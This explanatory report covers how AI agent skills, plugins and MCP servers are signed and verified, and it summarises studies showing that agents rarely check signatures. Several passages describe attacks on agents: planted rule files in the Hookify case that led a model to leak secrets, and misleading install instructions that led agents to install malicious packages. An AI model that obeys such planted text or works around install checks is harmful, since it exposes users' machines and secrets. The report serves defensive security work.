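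Under SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, the verifier first checks that the signature is genuine and that the digest in the provenance matches the file. It looks up the build platform in its own list of the highest level it trusts each platform to meet, regardless of what the platform claims. It then compares the source repository and other build inputs with the expected values, and should reject any input it doesn't recognize.

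The expected values can come from several places. A verifier can accept the first version of a package and raise an alert if the provenance of a later version differs. This approach, called trust on first use, doesn't protect the first installation, a serious gap for an agent that often installs packages its user has never seen. The publisher can also declare the values through an authenticated channel, ideally one where no single person can change them. In the Go programming language, a package's name is the address of its source repository, so the name gives the expected source. But if a user asks for the wrong name, the wrong package will pass every check as genuine.

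Where the check takes place also matters. If the registry checks provenance when it receives a package, every user benefits without doing anything. But users who rely on that check alone have no protection if an attacker takes over the registry. Checking again at installation protects against this, and against changes to the file on its way to the user.

### Checking more than the origin

Provenance is a statement by the platform that built the file. To check whether an attacker has interfered with that platform, another party can repeat the build and compare the results.

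The comparison is simplest when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same bytes. An independent rebuild from the same source should then have the same digest as the official file. If the digests match, an attacker who tampered with the official build must have made the same change to the rebuild. If they differ, someone needs to find out why. The cause may be harmless, since many builds include the current time or depend on the machine that runs them.

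Independent rebuilders can help even when their builds aren't byte-for-byte identical to the originals. They build packages from source on their own isolated systems and publish the results in their own repositories. Users who install from those repositories avoid any tampering with the original build platform, but they have to trust the rebuilder instead.

A rebuild is useful evidence only if the rebuilder is independent. SLSA warns that if all the rebuilders run the same build software, one flaw in it could let an attacker compromise them all. The choice of source matters too, because a rebuild reproduces anything harmful in its source. Rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and an honest rebuilder would reproduce the harmful version 2.4 of the note-taking tool.

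Rebuilding is also impractical for much closed-source software, because the owner would have to give outsiders access to the source or pay for several separate build systems of its own.

Few organizations can check every attestation for every package they use, let alone rebuild every package. A verification summary attestation lets them delegate the work. A trusted verifier checks the available evidence against a stated policy and signs a short summary in the in-toto format, following SLSA's specification. The summary gives the file's digest, the verifier, the time, the policy, whether the file passed and which SLSA levels it met. It can also count the dependencies at each level. SLSA's sample summary lists five at Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1.

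In addition to origin requirements, the policy behind a summary can require a code review, a scan for known vulnerabilities or a list of the software's components, each with its own attestation. A publisher can also use a summary to show that a check took place without revealing confidential details, such as a supplier's name.

A "passed" result in a summary means only that the package met the verifier's policy. If the policy required only Level 2 provenance, the summary gives no evidence that anyone read the code. The user also has to decide which verifiers to trust, and SLSA requires users to accept only specific combinations of signer and verifier. Otherwise an attacker could sign a summary for their own package and mark it as passed.

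## How are skills, plugins and MCP servers signed and verified?

The main formats and registries for agent add-ons do not require a signature. Signing tools such as Sigstore would work for most of them, and a few publishers already use such tools, but checking signatures is usually left to the harness or the user. The table compares five arrangements as of late 2026. One of them, ToolHive, is a program from Stacklok that runs MCP servers in containers.

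| Arrangement | What someone signs | Who checks | What happens without a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's verified skills | NVIDIA signs every file in the skill's folder | The user or an automated build system | Nothing, unless the user has a rule against it |
| Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared plugin format | Nothing | Each harness decides | Each harness decides |
| Official MCP Registry | Nothing, but publishers prove that they control the server's name | The registry checks the name | The registry lists the server |
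| Claude Code plugin marketplaces | Nothing, by Red Hat's account | Nobody | The plugin installs |
| ToolHive in strict mode | The project's build workflow signs the container | ToolHive | ToolHive refuses to run the server |

### NVIDIA's signed skills

A skill is a folder, so if only the main instruction file were signed, an attacker could change the scripts beside it without invalidating the signature. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers the whole folder, in a format that the Open Source Security Foundation developed for AI models. Strict verification also fails if someone added a file after signing, but users can turn that check off.

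NVIDIA signs a skill after reviewing it. Its staff scan the skill's folder with SkillSpector, then fix or accept the findings. NVIDIA also tests whether the skill improves an agent's work. A "skill card" records the owner, dependencies and known limitations. The signature lets users confirm that they have the folder NVIDIA reviewed, but not how good the review was. SkillSpector raises many false alarms, so reviewers probably have to dismiss many of its warnings and could dismiss a real one.

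The user has to run the check or set up a build system to do it. NVIDIA tells users to get the certificate they need from its skills repository on GitHub. If they also get the skill there, an intruder who could alter the repository could replace both. Checking the skill against a certificate saved earlier would expose the substitution.

### A plugin format with no field for a signature

On August 6, 2026, Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, which packages skills and MCP servers so that the same plugin works in different harnesses. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that Google joined the group the same day. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch.

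The group deliberately kept the shared format small, leaving publisher identity, provenance and signatures to each harness (Kirschner, 2026, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*). The Agent Plugins specification allows ten top-level fields in a plugin's manifest, the file that describes it, and none of them holds a signature or a digest. If a publisher adds such a field, harnesses must report it as unknown and ignore it. A harness maker can define a signature field in an area reserved for its own extensions, but other harnesses will ignore it. The fields for author and source repository are plain text that nobody has to verify.

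A publisher could still sign the whole folder from outside, as NVIDIA does with skills. But the folder may not contain all the code that runs. A plugin can start its MCP server with a program already on the user's machine, and one of the specification's examples uses npx, which can download packages from npm. The harness must also give the plugin a data folder that survives updates, for things like installed dependencies and generated code. If a malicious version leaves code there, updating to a clean version with a valid signature won't remove it.

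A project may sign its releases but not deliver the signed file to plugin users. Apache Magpie, which distributes agent skills, treats the signed source archive on the Apache Software Foundation's server as its official release. Its marketplace entries instead point to a Git tag, a name attached to one commit, so someone who installs from the marketplace gets the files at that tag without the archive's signature. Red Hat warns that an attacker may be able to move an unprotected tag to a malicious commit.

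Claude Code users often don't even have a tag, according to Red Hat's August 2026 account. Plugins are installed without a version pin or content digest, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the project's main branch at the time. A malicious commit reaches everyone who installs the plugin until somebody removes it. Red Hat advises publishers to release from protected tags and point users to them. It acknowledges that this only partly solves the problem, because users still have no digest to compare.

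Signing plugins is not technically difficult. Microsoft's *Tutorial 10 — Plugin Marketplace* describes an open toolkit with a marketplace where every plugin has a signature and a list of declared capabilities, and the installer verifies the signature. It is harder to get the developers of competing harnesses to agree on whose signatures to accept.

### A registry that checks names

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched its official registry in September 2025, and the documentation still called it a preview in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry stores only descriptions of servers. Each entry points to a package on a site such as npm or PyPI, or to the web address of a remote server.

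To publish an entry in the registry, a developer must prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in the server's name. Ordinary members of a GitHub organization can no longer publish under its name; only owners can. The package must also contain the server's name, which stops developers from listing someone else's package as their own.

That second check had a flaw for containers. *CVE-2026-45781*, as listed by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), records that the registry accepted a listing without checking it if the site hosting the container was refusing requests because of heavy traffic. A publisher could therefore claim a container they did not control. For every other type of package, the registry rejected the listing if the lookup failed. Version 1.7.9 of the registry fixed the flaw.

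Even when a package's name is correct, its code can change. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, only one type of package, a bundle called MCPB, must have a digest in its listing. The publisher supplies the digest, and harnesses compare it with the file before installation, but the registry never does. For containers, the publisher may give either a digest or a tag, and a tag can later point to a different container.

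Other MCP servers have only the protection their package registry provides. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's own signature shows only that a file matches what somebody uploaded, so a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Debian and Fedora offer more protection because they build packages on their own machines from source that approved packagers submit, then sign the result. npm and PyPI accept finished files from anyone with an account, so users need a provenance attestation to learn where a file came from, and many publishers don't have to supply one.

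The registry's operators leave malware scanning to others and tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They intend the listings mainly for marketplaces, which can add checks. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes a marketplace that adds them. For a server such as GitHub's, Stacklok's list records the expected source repository, build workflow and certificate issuer. In strict mode, ToolHive runs the server's container only if its signed provenance matches these values. This is a full verification policy, but Stacklok has to write and maintain the expected values for each server.

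### What OWASP asks registries to do

*AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, the second entry in OWASP's top-ten list of security risks for agent skills, notes that publishing on ClawHub once required only an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account. It recommends that a publisher with a verified identity sign a digest covering the instructions and every resource file the skill declares. NVIDIA's approach is stricter because its signature also reveals undeclared files.

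OWASP also wants publishers to pin all of a skill's dependencies by digest. It cites a YouTube-summarizing skill that looked clean but relied on a package with a misleadingly familiar name, which installed a backdoor. A signature on the skill's own folder would still have been valid, and pinning the package would have helped only if someone had examined it first.

Two further recommendations are that registries record every release, update and deletion in a public log, and that they be able to revoke a stolen signing key, a single version or everything from one publisher. Revocation is needed because a signature remains mathematically valid even after the key's owner discovers a theft. Harnesses would check for revocations each time they load a skill and could reuse an earlier result only for a limited time. A short limit blocks a revoked skill sooner, but an agent that loses its connection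 must then either refuse good skills or trust old information.

None of this applies to instructions that people copy. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, collected 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After adjusting for forks, which are declared copies of a whole repository, Madatha found that 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of one in an unrelated repository. About three quarters of the matching pairs were between different organizations. A copied file comes with no record of who wrote it or whether the author has since corrected it. Madatha built a tool that stores a digest of each approved file and checks it at installation. The checks worked in tests with planted violations, but Madatha has not yet studied how developers use the tool.

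### Signing a claim about what a skill does

A signature normally includes no statement about behaviour. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes adding one and using it to decide how often the harness asks a person for approval. Metere argues that without evidence of what a skill does, the harness has to ask before every action it cannot undo, which leads to approval fatigue.

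In this design, the publisher's manifest lists the skill's capabilities, such as reading files under a certain path or posting to a certain channel. It also records how thoroughly someone has verified that list.

| Verification level | Evidence | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Always |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for the list | When the action is outside the list |
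| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests | When the action is outside the list |
| Formal | A computer-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within the list | When the action is outside the list |

Before the agent reads any external content, the harness takes each skill through seven steps and refuses to load it if any of them fails:

1. Read the manifest, and reject missing or unknown fields.
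2. Find the signer in a locked list of trusted signers.
3. Verify the signature over the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. Confirm that the signer may sign material of this sensitivity.
5. Confirm that the user may load material of this sensitivity.
6. Confirm that the signer has the authority to attest the claimed verification level.
7. Register the declared capabilities with the gate, the part of the harness that allows or blocks each action.

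The sixth step prevents publishers from promoting their own skills, because a valid signature is not enough if the signer lacks the authority to promote. The agent cannot raise a skill's level during a session either. A person or policy must approve any edit the agent proposes to a loaded skill, and the edited version must be verified again before the next session.

Suppose a skill writes release notes and declares that it may post to one company channel. If the skill is unverified, the harness asks for approval before every post. At the declared level, the skill posts to that channel without asking, and the harness logs the action. Changes to local files need no approval at either level if the harness buffers them and can reverse them. Metere's paper is inconsistent about what happens if the skill tries to send a payment, which it never declared. In one passage the gate refuses the request,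 but in another the request can go to a person.

The declared level depends on the signer's judgement, and a signer who gets it wrong removes prompts that might have stopped an attack. The loss may be small, since people blocked few dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. At the tested level, the harness also compares its log of approved actions with the effects it can observe, and ends the session if they differ. Metere only sketches the adversarial tests that a skill would have to pass, so nobody has yet measured how many prompts the scheme would save or how many bad skills it would admit.

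### Skills that carry a proof

Metere presented the formal level only as a goal in that paper, then proposed a way to reach it in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026). The proposal resembles proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the recipient can check without trusting the sender.

Let D be the set of declared capabilities and T the set of capabilities that appear in a session. The goal is to show that T ⊆ D in every session the harness allows. Metere separates a skill's scripts, whose possible effects ordinary program analysis can bound, from the language model, whose output it cannot. The proof treats the model as an adversary that may request anything, and combines three methods:

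1. An analyser reads each script without running it and computes a set of effects that includes everything the script could do, and possibly more. That set must fit within D.
2. The harness examines each tool call from the model and rejects any that needs a capability outside D.
3. A model checker, a program that searches systematically for counterexamples, tries every sequence of calls up to a fixed length. It looks for one that would make the log of approved actions disagree with the actual effects.

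The third search is feasible only for short sequences. With ten declared capabilities, each call can be one of those ten or an eleventh that stands for everything undeclared, so there are 11⁸ (about 214 million) possible sequences of eight calls.

The publisher signs the resulting evidence and ships it with the skill, and the harness rechecks it at startup. Metere has released the three methods as open-source code with 53 tests and a demonstration on a sample skill. This prototype works, but it doesn't show how many ordinary marketplace skills could pass. If an analyser cannot determine which address a script will contact, it has to treat the script as able to contact any address, so some harmless scripts will probably fail.

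A proof of containment also doesn't show that a skill is harmless. The formal definition compares kinds of action but not their targets, so a backup skill could send the user's files to an attacker while staying within its declared capabilities. Someone still has to decide whether those capabilities are acceptable.

### Servers whose code the user never holds

All these methods require the user to have the code, but with a remote MCP server the user has only a web address. The Agent Plugins format requires an encrypted connection to that address, which confirms that replies come from the domain's owner but doesn't identify the program that produced them. A signature on the plugin covers the address but not the program behind it, so the signature stays valid if the operator replaces that program. The operator could also send different answers to reviewers and customers.

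*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body in August, proposes signing tool definitions and each message. The signatures would reveal tampering between the server and the agent, but they would not stop a dishonest server operator from signing a harmful reply.

Microsoft requires developers of MCP servers installed through Windows's own registry to list each server's tools in advance, and the list must exactly match what the server offers when it runs. This check catches a new tool, but not a change in how an existing tool behaves.

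A stronger option is remote attestation, where hardware in the server signs a digest of the software it has loaded. A harness could require this before connecting to the server, and again at intervals because the software may change. The harness would still need a trusted digest to compare against, so the server's operator would have to publish the software or let a trusted party review it. A program with the right digest can also take new instructions from a database that the digest doesn't cover.

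Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, test what a server does instead of what it runs. Their method identifies a tool by its answers:

1. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a set of valid test inputs, called probes, and stores the answers.
2. Before later use, it secretly picks some of these probes and sends them to every tool that might be the approved one.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores how far each answer differs from the stored one, from 0 to 1.
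4. It picks the tool with the lowest average score, but makes no choice if even that score is too high or if two tools are too close to tell apart.

The number of probes needed, m, depends mostly on how differently an impostor behaves. Chen and colleagues prove that if the approved tool is among N candidates, choosing the lowest score is wrong with probability at most δ when

m > (2/γ²) ln(2N/δ).

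Here γ is the smallest gap between the approved tool's expected score and that of any impostor. The proof assumes independent random probes. For nine candidates, a 5% error limit and a gap of 0.5, 48 probes are enough. Doubling the number of candidates raises this only to 53. With nine candidates and an impostor that behaves more like the original, reducing the gap to 0.1, the number rises to 1,178.

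The measured error rates vary with the conditions. Percentages in the table are shares of all checks.

| Situation | ProbeID chose or accepted a tool | It was the wrong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tool among eight impostors, up to 12 fixed probes, forced choice | 100% | 4.4% |
| Same, but choosing only when very confident | 15.3% | 0% |
| Approved tool present, 32 random probes, free to abstain | 78.4% | 0% |
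| Only an impostor present, and some probes could expose it; 32 random probes | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Only an impostor present, and no probe could expose it | 100% | 100% |

In the first situation, the impostors had copied the description, so software that chose tools by description was right about 11% of the time, no better than picking one of nine at random. Checking whether the answers matched exactly worked as well there as ProbeID's scoring. The advantage over descriptions therefore comes more from probing the tools than from ProbeID's formula.

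The last row shows the main weakness, though it is based on only two tools. Any impostor that answers the stored probes correctly will pass, including a server that secretly copies a user's messages. If the tool was already malicious when someone approved it, ProbeID will only confirm that it has not changed. Probes are also real requests, so they suit a weather lookup better than a tool that sends payments.

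In a small trial with an agent, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks that used corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's success rate was the same with and without ProbeID, so users would not have noticed the corruption from failed tasks.

Chen and colleagues also probed 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, keeping the servers' versions pinned. Seven tools' answers changed despite the pinning, in three cases after the same version was reinstalled. This isn't evidence of attacks, since a server may fetch live data or newer dependencies, but an automatic alarm would have to distinguish such changes from malicious ones.

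### When the signed file is a set of instructions

A skill's instructions present a similar difficulty, even when the user has a complete copy of them. A matching digest shows that the wording hasn't changed, but the effect of the instructions also depends on the model, the user's request and the rest of the conversation. A skill that behaved well with one model during review may lead the next model to take an extra step. A verification policy could require reviewers to record the model and harness they tested with alongside the approved digest, and to test again when the model changes. Metere's gate helps because it limits the agent's actions regardless of how the model interprets the text.

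Files outside an approved add-on can also change what it does. Red Hat describes a flaw that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from whichever project the user had open and passed them to the model through a channel it trusted. The researchers wrote five sets of harmful instructions that looked like ordinary project conventions. All five led Claude Opus 4.6 to leak secrets from the machine, and the model flagged none of them. Anthropic closed the report as intended behaviour because the user had already trusted the project folder. A signature on Hookify would have stayed valid because the harmful text was in the project and the plugin had not changed.

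## Do agents check signatures when they are available?

Agents almost never check signatures unless something makes them. In a September 2026 experiment, agents opened a signature or similar evidence before installing in about one trial in 200, and never ran a command to verify it. Most add-on formats leave the check to the harness or the user, and a user might expect a capable agent to do it before installing anything.

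### Nine copies of each project

Shan (2026) preregistered the experiment reported in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, depositing the hypothesis, method and planned analysis before the first trial, and so could not pick the most striking comparison afterwards. Shan departed from the plan only once, to replace a model that had produced no usable output in pilot runs.

Shan drew six real research projects at random from a list of 87, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing, and skipped any that an agent could not plausibly install. Each project then got nine copies. One was an unmodified control, and four each had one added trust signal:

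- a cryptographic signature on the project's release
- a provenance attestation
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program
- a security file that states the project's official channels

Two more copies had a signature or attestation from an identity the project had not declared, as a forged or hijacked release would. Another had all four valid signals. The last had contradictory metadata of a kind Shan had found in real projects, such as an outdated archive record.

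In each trial, an agent in a fresh container received one copy and a request to install it. Shan built two harnesses, one that requested approval before every command and one that ran commands directly. The main study had 1,920 trials with three models. A smaller supplement tested only the control and the copy with all four signals, using three more models, including some of the most capable then available.

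Shan scored the trials from the container's logs of opened files and executed commands, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. A trial counted as positive if the agent opened a signal before it decided whether to install. Reading the README did not count, nor did opening a signal after the installation ran.

### Nine openings and no verification

| Copy of the project | Trials | Agent opened a signal first |
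|---|---|---|
| Unmodified control | 384 | 0 |
| Bill of materials | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong signer | 192 | 1 |
| Attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Attestation, wrong signer | 192 | 0 |
| Official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four signals | 192 | 0 |
| Contradictory metadata | 192 | 1 |

In total, 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%) were positive. The preregistered test compared the copies that had signals, where 8 of 1,344 trials were positive, with the control, where none of 384 were. It gave p = 0.50, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

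Eight positive trials are too few for the test to detect an effect, so this result does not show that signals have none. The copies with signals had 3.5 times as many trials as the control, so all eight positives would come from those copies about 13% of the time even if signals made no difference. The control copies also lacked the added files, which left agents little to open. The more informative result is how rarely agents opened the signals when they were present.

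Opening a file does not verify it, and no agent ran a verification command in any of the 2,114 completed trials, including the supplement. Agents therefore did not notice the wrong signers. A signature from the wrong identity looks like any other until someone checks it.

Checking signatures would have given an agent only modest protection, because the expected key for the signed releases was listed in a file inside the project's own folder, where an attacker could usually replace the key along with the release.

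The more expensive models did not do better.

| Model | Cost per trial | Trials | Agent opened a signal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | No charge | 1,200 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.01 | 360 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.10 | 360 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | $0.05 | 72 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | $0.07 | 72 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | $1.00 | 50 | 0 |

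The overall 0.5% depends heavily on this mix of models. Qwen accounts for five eighths of the main study and usually finished in two turns, too few to explore the project. Sonnet took about 21 turns on average and opened a signal first in 2.5% of its trials. Only Sonnet opened the attestation, in four of the 36 trials in which it had that copy. Sonnet may be more likely to open attestations than other signals, but four cases are weak evidence.

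### What the trials leave out

The containers had no network access, so 1,214 of the 1,779 installation commands failed, nearly all because a dependency was unavailable. Shan scored the decision to install, which the agent made before it could see the failure. But without a connection, none of these agents could look up a signature in a public log.

The agents also installed from a folder they were given. A user who provides a folder and asks an agent to install it seems to have decided to trust it, and an agent might be more careful with a package it has to find and download itself.

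Each harness used one fixed prompt, which did not ask for verification. The experiment therefore measures what agents do by default, and they may be able to do more on request.

In the harness with approvals, a script granted all 4,498 requests. Only 3 of 960 trials were positive, compared with 6 of 960 without approvals, which suggests that having to ask does not make an agent more careful. The result does not show what a person would refuse, although a user with approval fatigue may behave much like the script.

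Sonnet also reached the limit of 30 turns in 75 of its 360 trials and produced unreadable output in another 81. Three of its nine positive trials ended in one of these ways without an installation, so the agent opened a signal and then installed the project in only six. All nine positive trials came from two of the six projects, and most were from faasm, which lacks the usual Python packaging files. Agents may have opened more files there simply because they were looking for a way to install it.

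The supplement is small. Shan stopped the Fable trials at 50 of the planned 72 when spending reached the preregistered cap of $100. None of the 50 trials was positive, but Fable's true rate could still be as high as 7%. All the trials ran between August 30 and September 3, so newer models may behave differently.

These limits make it very uncertain how often agents open signals, but much less uncertain whether they verify them by default. Even Sonnet, which investigated more than any other model in the study, ran no verification command in 360 trials, which puts its rate in this setting at about 1% or less. Similarly, in an earlier pilot by Shan, six of the ten projects published a statement of their official channels, but none of the 60 records of agents' decisions mentioned one.

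### Warning signs that agents do notice

Agents are better at noticing some signs of an attack than at looking for evidence that software comes from a trustworthy source. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) put misleading installation instructions into ordinary project files and asked agents to set the projects up. They tested 12 scenarios on nine combinations of four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) and seven models. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

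Agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run. They did worse when the false name was plausible, such as the real name without its hyphen. Cursor installed such packages in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus 4.8 caught them in all 30 runs in both harnesses that ran it. Most combinations of model and harness missed packages from an untrusted source. No combination refused a version with a published security flaw in any of 270 runs, although Opus 4.8 often mentioned the flaw after installing it.

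Bagmar and Saraf also kept the model and the project identical and changed only the harness.

| Model and attack | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, untrusted source on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, untrusted source on the internet | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Neither harness is consistently safer, and a test of a model in one harness may not predict its behaviour in another. The researchers credit the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's system prompt. These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the two products differ in many other ways. Shan's harnesses differed only in the approval step, and the pause made no visible difference. However, so few agents opened anything in that experiment that a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

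The successful refusals didn't involve signatures either. When Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted source in Claude Code, it downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that it would collect credentials. Reviewing the contents this way works only when the harmful part is visible and the agent decides to look.

### Telling the agent to check

Instructions can greatly change this behaviour. Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models in Codex increasingly specific security instructions. Each percentage in the table comes from 15 runs.

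| Instruction | Caught an untrusted source hidden in a project file | Caught a version with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any source other than the official registry | 93% | 0% |

The second column stays at zero because none of the instructions mentioned versions. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known security flaws, it refused the flawed package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The models evidently had the knowledge but applied it only to what the instructions named.

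In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review, Sonnet identified the package in all ten, but the package's code had already run.

Asking agents to verify signatures would probably also raise the rate above zero, but neither study tested this. Verifying a signature is harder than spotting an unfamiliar web address, because the agent has to find the signature, have a program that can check it, and know which signer to expect. Other text the agent reads can also weaken the effect of the request, including a README that an attacker may have written to explain why the check is unnecessary.

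### Projects with nothing to verify

Often there is no signature to check. In a hand-checked set of 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with a bill of materials. An agent that required a signature would have rejected 28 of the 30.

Records that do exist often disagree. *Does Research Software Agree with Itself?* (Shan, 2026) compared the descriptions that 117 research projects publish about themselves in places such as citation files, archives and package registries. Only 62 projects had at least two descriptions to compare, and in 52 of those (83.9%) the descriptions disagreed on the title, authors, version, year or permanent identifier. Half of the conflicts between different records arose because one record described a paper about the software instead of the software itself. These mistakes are mostly innocent,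 so an agent that treated every contradiction as a warning would distrust most honest projects. Only 16 of the 117 projects had a security file, the usual place to state official channels.

Signatures are unusually rare in research software. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled npm packages that publish new versions regularly and found signed provenance for 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a broader sample. That is enough to make checking worthwhile, but a rule that rejected every package without provenance would block about half of the popular ones.

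Agents that maintain release systems rarely deal with signature checks either. According to *Nothing Breaks* (2026), agents edited 9,659 files for release or build automation in a large collection of public code changes, and only 23 of those files (0.24%) mentioned a program that verifies signatures. None of the edits removed or weakened a check, and seven added one.

### Moving the check out of the agent's hands

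Agents install too many packages for a person to realistically check them instead. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports figures from Bloom Security, the company that found the SlugFest flaw in npm's trusted publishing. Across dozens of large organizations, agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. At five minutes each, checking 350 packages would take a person about 29 hours a month, and that count excludes the packages' dependencies.

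Bloom's figures come from a company that sells security products, and they are hard to reconcile. The article also gives a rate of two to three direct installations a day for developer machines, or 60 to 90 a month. The total approaches 350 only if that rate applies to each of about five agents on the machine. Even 60 to 90 a month is more than most people would check carefully.

Shan concludes that the harness has to verify signatures, because neither the model nor the approval step did. The experiment shows that these models did not verify signatures when given an ordinary request and a harness with no verification step. The evidence for Shan's conclusion is weaker, because the experiment did not test whether a harness that verifies signatures would work, and it did not rule out that a better prompt would get the models to verify them.

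There is still a good argument for having ordinary software check signatures, because it can calculate whether a signature matches a file and an approved signer. A model's judgement adds little, and the model might forget to check. Bagmar and Saraf tried a similar approach with a program of about 400 lines that Claude Code runs before it installs a Python package. The program checks the package's name, age, source and known security flaws, and blocks the command if anything looks wrong. It caught 10 of 11 scenarios, including the flawed versions that every agent had installed. It missed an error message recommending a real but unrelated package, which every agent had refused.

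The researchers wrote the program with those 11 scenarios in mind, so it would probably do worse than 10 of 11 against new attacks. It covers only one way of installing Python packages and does not check signatures. Its name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, so false alarms look manageable.

The package installer can do the check instead of the harness. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. It ranks trusted publishing above provenance, and provenance above no evidence. If a project has turned the rule on, it should apply equally to people and agents, even if an agent doesn't check provenance itself.

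Santos-Grueiro found that the rule blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One harmless release caused 14 of the 16 blocked packages in the popular group. The release was a security fix for an old version of semver, a very widely used library, and a maintainer had published it by hand without provenance.

The rule also needs a history to compare with, and only 17.5% of 1,654 compromised npm packages had published such evidence before the attack. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen publishing credentials, and the rule flagged 17 of their 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, because it checks what kind of evidence a release has, not who signed it. Refusing any release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of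 the 41.

A harness that followed a full verification policy, with a named signer for each package, would close that gap. Someone would have to supply the expected signers for hundreds of packages a month and decide how to handle the many unsigned ones. A test of such a harness would also need to record whether the agent works around a refusal.

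## How did malicious packages come to carry valid provenance?

Attackers published malicious packages through honest projects' own release systems, which gave the packages valid provenance. The attestations listed the correct repository and workflow, so even a harness that checked every package against a named publisher would have accepted them. The same check would have caught an attacker who published from outside the release system, as one did with axios in March 2026.

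### A missing attestation on axios

axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, from the lead maintainer's npm account. Version 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0 but listed one extra dependency, which axios never used. Installing that dependency also installed a program for controlling the machine remotely, although bugs limited what the program could do on Windows and Linux.

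The attacker had spent about two weeks deceiving the maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account. The attacker posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing company chat workspace and arranged a video call. During the call, the maintainer saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the npm account.

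npm's records showed that something was wrong. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, compared the entries for the two versions. The genuine 1.14.0 had come from the project's GitHub workflow through trusted publishing. The malicious 1.14.1 had come straight from the maintainer's account, without the usual evidence of origin. The project had set up trusted publishing for this series of releases, but npm still accepted uploads made directly from the account.

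A verification policy that named the workflow would therefore have refused 1.14.1. pnpm's optional rule against releases with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, which was already available, would have refused it too. According to pnpm (2025), such a downgrade is often a sign that someone has stolen a maintainer's credentials. It is unclear how many users had turned the rule on. Another tool gained a similar check about a week after the attack, and its release notes use axios as the example (SourceForge, 2026).

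The other malicious version, 0.30.4, is a harder case because axios still published its older 0.x series with a long-lived token, so releases in that series normally had no attestation. pnpm's rule would probably have blocked 0.30.4 too, because 1.14.0 had stronger evidence, but it would have blocked a genuine 0.x release for the same reason. aube's *Trust policy downgrades*, which documents a similar rule, lists parallel version series among the innocent causes of a refusal.

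Outsiders noticed the attack within about 40 minutes and reported it on GitHub, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. A second maintainer lacked the permissions to remove that account from the project and had to contact npm, which withdrew both versions about three hours after the first appeared. Organizations were safe, according to SANS, if they had pinned an earlier version or blocked installation scripts, and neither measure depends on provenance.

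### TanStack's six minutes

On May 11, 2026, another attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Each package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). All 84 versions carried genuine attestations.

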